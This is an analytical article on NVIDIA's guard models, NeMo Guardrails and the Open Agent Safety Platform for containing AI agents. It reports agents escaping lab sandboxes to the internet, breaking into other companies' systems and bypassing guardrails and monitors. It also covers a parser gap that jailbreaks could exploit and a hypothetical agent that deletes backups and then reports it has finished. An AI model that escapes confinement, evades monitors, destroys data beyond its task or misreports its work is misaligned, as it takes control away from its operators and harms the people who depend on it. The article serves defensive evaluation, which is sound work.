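| June 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | All of these in one model, 12 languages |

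NVIDIA also offers two companion models with narrower purposes. One checks whether a message belongs in the conversation (topic control), and the other detects jailbreaks. A jailbreak can contain no violence, hate or other listed harm, so it makes sense to check for it separately.

Joshi and colleagues built the multilingual dataset, with 386,661 samples, almost entirely by machine. One model picked out samples tied to a particular culture, such as a joke about an ethnic group that may mean nothing in another country. A second model rewrote these samples in English for the target culture, changing names, festivals or the group being mocked. Samples such as "What steps should I take to rob a house?" needed no rewriting. Google Translate then translated the samples into the other languages. Finally, the software translated each sample back into English and discarded it if Safety Guard V2 now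 gave it a different safety label.

Across eight tests in up to nine languages, the average F1 (out of 100) was 64.2 for V2, 83.1 for the competing model PolyGuard and 84.2 for the new model. Most of the gain over V2 came from translation, since a version without the cultural rewriting already scored 81.7 and the rewriting added about one point. On prompts from NVIDIA's multilingual test set, V2 scored 63.9, while Llama 3.1 8B, the model it was built from, scored 77.6 without any fine-tuning as a guard model. Training on English alone seems to have made V2 worse at judging prompts in other languages.

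The rewriting changes the references in a sample but keeps NVIDIA's taxonomy. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy can still omit harms specific to one culture.

Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B takes a policy written in ordinary language along with the conversation. It can answer immediately or write a short explanation first. The design follows experiments in *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), in which Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien trained guard models on explanations written by DeepSeek-R1. They tested custom policies, some of which contradicted the training taxonomy, for instance by permitting slurs in a game.

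On ordinary safety tests, one-sentence explanations and full ones about 20 times as long both had an average F1 of 0.841. On the custom policies, where reasoning helped most, full explanations scored 0.878, single sentences 0.854 and no explanations 0.845, so shortening the explanations lost about three quarters of the benefit. NVIDIA trained the released model on single sentences to keep it fast. That model has a different base and different training data, so the exact drop may differ.

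NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) also gives little reason to leave reasoning on by default. Its reported scores for nine custom policies average 0.85 with or without reasoning. Reasoning raised the score for a game developer's policy from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered the score for a film producer's from 0.86 to 0.73. A developer using the model would have to test both settings on their own policy.

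Images remain difficult for the model. On MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests with pictures, its accuracy was 0.55, so it missed nearly half of them. It also blocked 6% of a set of ordinary document questions, all of which NVIDIA assumed to be safe. That rate would produce many false positives in an office assistant that routinely reads invoices.

### The toolkit today

NeMo Guardrails now lets developers put rails in five places. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a late refund. Input rails check the message before it reaches the main model. The jailbreak, content-safety and topic-control models usually run here. Dialogue rails are the Colang flows from 2023, which label the message and choose the next step. If the chatbot looks up the refund policy, retrieval rails can reject a passage or hide personal details in it. Execution rails check the calls to outside tools, such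 as the shop's payment system, and what those tools return. Output rails check the draft reply, often with the same content-safety model that checked the message.

Most applications don't need all five types of rail. With a topic-control model on the input, a developer can keep a chatbot on topic without writing any flows. The toolkit's newer engine, IORails, which NVIDIA introduced in version 0.21.0, runs only input and output rails. Configurations that need anything else run on the older engine. Colang still works, but much of the recent development has focused on checking a model's inputs and outputs rather than scripting its responses.

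Several changes are for agents, language model applications that use tools to carry out tasks. A check on the user's message does not cover hidden instructions in a web page that an agent reads. The 2025 release notes *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.17.0* list new rails for the tool calls a model proposes and for the results those calls return. Version 0.21.0 added a component that applies input and output rails to agents built with LangChain, a programming framework.

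As of early November 2026, the latest release was 0.24.1. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, it lets the toolkit read Nemotron 3.5's replies, which are lines of plain text instead of V2's structured format. Version 0.24.0 had fixed a more serious problem, in which the toolkit could treat a content-safety reply that it failed to parse as a passed check. The 2024 jailbreak tests had shown that an attack can make a guard model produce nonsense, so an attacker could plausibly have used this gap.

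### Speed and users

The rails of 2023 were slow partly because their model calls ran one after another. Independent checks can run at the same time, so that the user waits only for the slowest one. NVIDIA also added a cache in version 0.18.0, so that a repeated message doesn't need a second call to the guard model. In version 0.22.0, NVIDIA added an option for IORails to start the main model's reply before the input checks finish.

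NVIDIA says on its product page that five rails running in parallel on its own chips add about half a second of delay. The refused apple pie request in the older demonstration took about three seconds, but that included more than the checks. NVIDIA also claims that the rails improve compliance with policy, by 1.4 times in one place on the page and 1.5 times in another. If the second figure is right, at most two thirds of the responses complied before the rails were added. The page does not give the policy, the test messages or the number of harmless requests blocked, so the delay figure is more useful to a developer than the compliance figure.

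Public evidence of adoption is modest. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, reported in April 2025 that the toolkit had seen "significant adoption across our teams", and rated it "Trial" in its regular review of technologies. The Nemotron 3.5 model had 7,444 downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, in one month of 2026. That count leaves out companies that get the model through NVIDIA's own services, and a download does not mean anyone put the model into production.

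## 2024 to 2026: Outside assessments and NVIDIA's move to agent containment

Most outside criticism concerns runtime guardrails in general, with NVIDIA's toolkit as one of several examples. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a position paper led by researchers at the University of Liverpool, reviews it alongside Llama Guard and Guardrails AI, an open-source tool that checks whether a model's output has the structure and quality the developer asked for. The paper's main criticism is that none of these tools comes with a guarantee.

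### Checks without guarantees

Llama Guard "lacks guaranteed reliability", they write, because its verdict depends on how well a language model understands the harm categories and applies them. They tie the effectiveness of NeMo Guardrails to its similarity search, but a topical rail can also fail at the next step, when a model picks the message's label. Once a message has its label, a fixed flow with a set reply runs the same way every time. A developer can therefore be sure what the bot will do with a message labelled "ask about politics", but not that every message about politics will get that label.

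The paper predates NVIDIA's current guard models. These also return a model's judgement, so the argument still applies to them.

Dong and colleagues would prefer a certified bound, which is a proof that no change to an input within a stated limit can alter the result. For example, a proof might show that a blocked message stays blocked when any two of its words are replaced. Such a proof would be useful, but it would cover less than the word "guarantee" suggests. It wouldn't apply if a user rewrote the whole message, and it wouldn't show that the original verdict was right.

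Their other proposal, which is easier to act on, is for developers to build guardrails the way engineers build safety-critical software for cars and aircraft, starting with a written specification and ending with verification, validation and release. The specification is often the hard part. Privacy may matter less inside a company than in public, laws differ between countries, and two requirements can conflict, so they want people from several disciplines to settle the requirements. They think the existing tools supply only basic infrastructure, such as a language for writing rules, without thorough studies of whether a developer can build a satisfactory guardrail from it. NVIDIA comes close to conceding this when it advises treating the sample prompts as a starting point.

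Embedded rails, such as the refusals trained into the main model, have no guarantee either. A developer who rejected every check without one would have to reject those too, and would have no checks left. The lack of a guarantee is a better reason to measure how often a rail fails than to leave it out.

### Unfamiliar messages

Measured failure rates depend heavily on whose messages go into the test. *JurEE Not Judges* (Nasrabadi, 2024) reviews research on language models fine-tuned to judge text and concludes that they often do well on the kind of task they were trained on but struggle on other tasks. Extra instructions and step-by-step reasoning don't help them much, and sometimes make them worse.

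Results for NVIDIA's models fit this description. The Defensive model did worse than Llama Guard on OpenAI's moderation data, and Safety Guard V2 did worse than its own base model outside English. WildGuard, which is not an NVIDIA model, also did worse on data that was new to it.

Sometimes a chatbot needs checks for categories that a general guard model may not cover. Nasrabadi was building checks for a bank's chatbots, and the bank's list of messages needing special treatment includes complaints, off-topic questions and signs that a customer is vulnerable. If a customer writes that a partner controls all their money, a general guard model could apply its own taxonomy perfectly and still treat the message as ordinary, because it contains nothing harmful.

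Nasrabadi's solution is a group of small classifiers, each trained to recognise one kind of risk and give a probability, so that the bank can set a separate threshold for each. The training data includes messages from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's own chatbots, labelled by its specialists. Nasrabadi reports better accuracy and lower cost than with large general models acting as judges. However, the test set was built in-house and draws on the same sort of public data as the training set, so this comparison, too, probably favoured the classifiers. Nasrabadi also argues that language-model judges inherently cannot give probabilities. This claim is too strong, because Llama Guard's probability of answering "unsafe" serves this purpose.

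Makers of guard models have responded to this criticism with models that take a written policy as input. These models help a bank that can describe what it wants, but the bank still needs its own labelled messages to test whether the model applies the policy correctly.

### When most messages are harmless

Even an accurate filter can be wrong most of the time when it blocks a message. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of harmful messages and 2% of harmless ones, about the same as the best result in the 2023 moderation test, and 1% of a chatbot's traffic is harmful. Out of 100,000 messages, 1,000 are harmful, and the filter blocks 990 of them. It also blocks 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless messages, so two out of three blocks are mistakes.

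The filter is the same in every row of the table below. Only the share of harmful messages changes.

| Harmful share of traffic | Correct blocks per 100,000 | Wrong blocks per 100,000 | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,500 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 7% | 6,930 | 1,860 | 79% |
| 1% | 990 | 1,980 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,998 | 5% |

The first row has the same mix as the 2023 test, and the second has roughly the mix in ToxicChat. In general, if *p* is the harmful share, *r* the share of harmful messages that the filter blocks and *f* the share of harmless messages that it blocks, then

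share of blocks that are correct = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

For 90% of blocks to be correct when 1% of traffic is harmful, *f* would have to fall from 2% to about 0.11%, or one wrongly blocked message per 900 harmless ones. A test with 100 harmless prompts, like the one in 2023, is far too small to measure a rate that low.

Adding checks makes this worse if any one of them can block a message. Five checks that each stop 2% of harmless messages, and err independently, would together stop almost 10%. The problem is worse for agents, because one task can involve many steps. A check with the same 2% rate, applied to each of 50 harmless steps, would have a 64% chance of interrupting the task at least once. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true figures would probably be lower, but a rate tolerable in a chatbot could make an agent unusable.

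Defenders can reply that missing a harmful message can do more harm than blocking a harmless one. In the 1% example, the filter cuts the harmful messages that get through from 1,000 to 10 and lets 98% of harmless messages pass. For a service used by children, 1,980 unnecessary refusals may be acceptable.

The application can also send the 2,970 flagged messages to a second, slower check and refuse only those it also flags. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 980 harmful messages and 40 harmless ones would remain blocked, so 96% of the final blocks would be correct. That figure is optimistic because two guard models trained on similar data will often be wrong about the same messages. Still, it shows that how a developer combines rails can matter as much as each rail's accuracy.

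These rates apply only to the attacks tested, and Dong and colleagues warn that defences that stop known attacks often fail against stronger ones.

### Harm outside the text

A chatbot does harm mostly through what it writes, but NVIDIA notes that an agent can also read files, use tools, and write and run code. For example, an agent asked to free up space on a server might delete the only backups and then report that it has finished. A filter that reads only the request and the reply would find nothing to block, because both messages are harmless.

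NVIDIA uses the term "agent drift" for an agent moving away from its operator's instructions. *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* (Abinaya, 2026) lists the causes NVIDIA gives, including ambiguous prompts, bugs, missing tools and very long tasks. None of these requires a malicious user, so a check designed to spot malicious messages may have nothing to detect.

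NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* describes several incidents in summer 2026 in which AI agents went beyond their intended limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, each reported such incidents. Some agents found an unexpected route from a laboratory environment to the open internet, and some got into other companies' systems. The agents were working on long tasks with reduced model safeguards, so the incidents don't show how a normally protected application would have fared.

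A wider but less certain count comes from unnamed sources, who told Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents that outside evaluators would consider problematic (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"*). Examples include agents bypassing guardrails and trying to bypass monitors.

NeMo Guardrails has partly addressed this criticism with its newer rails for tool calls. In the server example, such a rail could stop the command that deletes the backups. But it can check only the calls that the application sends through it, and it will stop the command only if someone has foreseen that deleting those files would be harmful or a model recognises the danger at the time.

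### The case for keeping rails

Dong and colleagues criticize current guardrails but still want more of them. Further safety training requires access to the model and a lot of computing power, and a company that rents a closed model may have neither. The company can still filter inputs and outputs without that access, read the filter's rules, and change them the same day if they block the wrong thing.

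Part of the argument for layered checks is that each layer can catch some of what the previous one missed. If the main model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a rail catches 80% of the rest, only 2% get through. But this requires the rail to catch 80% of the requests that got past the main model, which are likely to be the difficult ones. The toolkit's original prompted checks are especially vulnerable to this problem when the same model both answers and checks. A separately trained guard model, or a fixed rule that uses no model, is more likely to make different mistakes from the main model.

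Nasrabadi reports that some teams spend more on guardrails than on answering users' questions. A cheap rule that covers the most damaging cases may be a better use of money than another large model.

### The Open Agent Safety Platform

On 28 September 2026 NVIDIA announced the Open Agent Safety Platform, a design for limiting what agents can do, whatever their models decide. In its launch post, NVIDIA (2026) compares the platform to the web browser. It argues that the web became safer because browsers began confining each page so that a malicious one could not infect the rest of the computer, not because site owners promised to behave well. NVIDIA wants similar confinement for agents, with controls that the agent can neither change nor bypass.

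OpenShell, the platform's open-source software, is meant to confine agents. It runs each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, and by default refuses access to anything the agent's task doesn't require. Sentry, a separate monitor that runs on NVIDIA's BlueField-4 networking hardware, is meant to watch what agents do and isolate any agent that tries to go beyond its limits, even if that agent has interfered with the software around it.

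NVIDIA distinguishes between behavioural controls, which influence what an agent tries to do, and infrastructure controls, which set what it is able to do. It considers both necessary but only infrastructure controls "authoritative". For example, a shop could tell its refund agent never to pay out more than $100, a behavioural control that works as long as the model follows it. Or it could use an infrastructure control and give the agent an account that cannot issue larger refunds. The agent might still misunderstand a customer or fall for a lie, but it could not pay out $5,000 in one refund.

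This goes some way towards the guarantees that Dong and colleagues wanted, by changing what has to be proved. A company can specify which files an agent may open, whereas there is no exact definition of a harmful sentence. Justin Boitano, NVIDIA's vice president of enterprise AI, said that developers can use OpenShell to formally check that an agent has the authority its job needs and no more, according to ABC News' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026), an Associated Press report. NVIDIA's product page, *OpenShell*, makes the narrower claim that the software can check whether a policy's permissions stay within boundaries the operator has defined, so the operator still has to decide how much authority the job needs.

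In a longer version of the AP story, Chan and D'Innocenzio (2026) quote Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who called the platform a "step in the right direction" and then asked what a good security policy would be. NVIDIA concedes that a policy can be wrong and that enforcement can fail. Permissions are also poorly suited to judging content. An agent that is allowed to email customers may send them an insulting or false message, and catching that requires checking the email's text.

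### Where NeMo Guardrails fits

NVIDIA's main descriptions of the platform do not name a role for NeMo Guardrails, although there would seem to be one. The OpenShell page describes the platform as a combination of OpenShell, Sentry and BlueField-4. *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* gives example products for five layers of an agent system, but NeMo Guardrails is not among them.

NVIDIA's developer page still presents NeMo Guardrails, the older approach, as a way to keep agentic applications "safe, reliable, and aligned". NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* lists guardrails in general, along with identity, permissions, logs and evaluation, among the parts of an agent system on which safety depends. The toolkit is therefore best understood as a separate product that a developer could use with the platform.

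Under NVIDIA's distinction, a rail that relies on a model's judgement is closer to a behavioural control. One of the company's design rules suggests how the two kinds of control could work together. Risk signals, such as a score for unusual activity, may reduce an agent's access but must never increase it. A guard model's "unsafe" verdict could serve as such a signal. If the verdict was mistaken, the agent would temporarily lose some access, and if the model missed something, the agent would still have only its original permissions.

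### Announced, adopted and tested

Reports differ on what the platform's early supporters had committed to. Abinaya writes that more than 100 organisations "back" it, including model providers, chip companies and energy providers. The AP reports that NVIDIA said more than 100 were already using it at launch, and names Microsoft, Perplexity, Accenture and JPMorgan Chase. An organisation can back the design without running every agent inside it, so the number alone doesn't show which commitment these supporters had made.

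Later announcements leave a similar gap. On 21 October NVIDIA introduced the OpenShell Reference Architecture, which Pogorelec (2026), in *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries*, describes as hardware and software for monitoring and controlling a business's agents. In a press release of 1 December, NVIDIA listed IBM, Palantir, Perplexity and ServiceNow among the companies that had adopted OpenShell. On the same day Delgado (2026), in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access to Open Source*, wrote that OpenShell "is coming to" Perplexity's Portable Computer and ServiceNow's desktop agent, so "adopted" may include products that do not have it yet. OpenShell is available to download, and NVIDIA numbers the current releases 0.1.x in its documentation, which usually indicates software at an early stage.

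In the boldest claim, Boitano said that, from what NVIDIA knew, the platform could have stopped a group of OpenAI agents from hacking into Hugging Face if the laboratories had been using the platform for their evaluations. This is plausible, since confinement is meant to prevent this kind of escape. But it is a seller's opinion about an incident at another company. Testing it would require recreating the conditions and letting capable agents try to get out.

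Boitano also said that Sentry can quarantine a suspicious agent in milliseconds. Besides its speed, a buyer would need to know how many dangerous agents it misses and how many well-behaved ones it stops. As with message filters, if dangerous agents are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most of the agents Sentry quarantines are well-behaved.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, treats rogue agents as an engineering problem, while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the debate because, as Bomey points out, using AI to monitor AI will increase demand for the kind of chips it sells. Outside researchers can inspect OpenShell's code, and NVIDIA says developers can extend it to run on rival platforms, including those from Arm and Intel, but testing Sentry as NVIDIA has designed it requires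 NVIDIA hardware.
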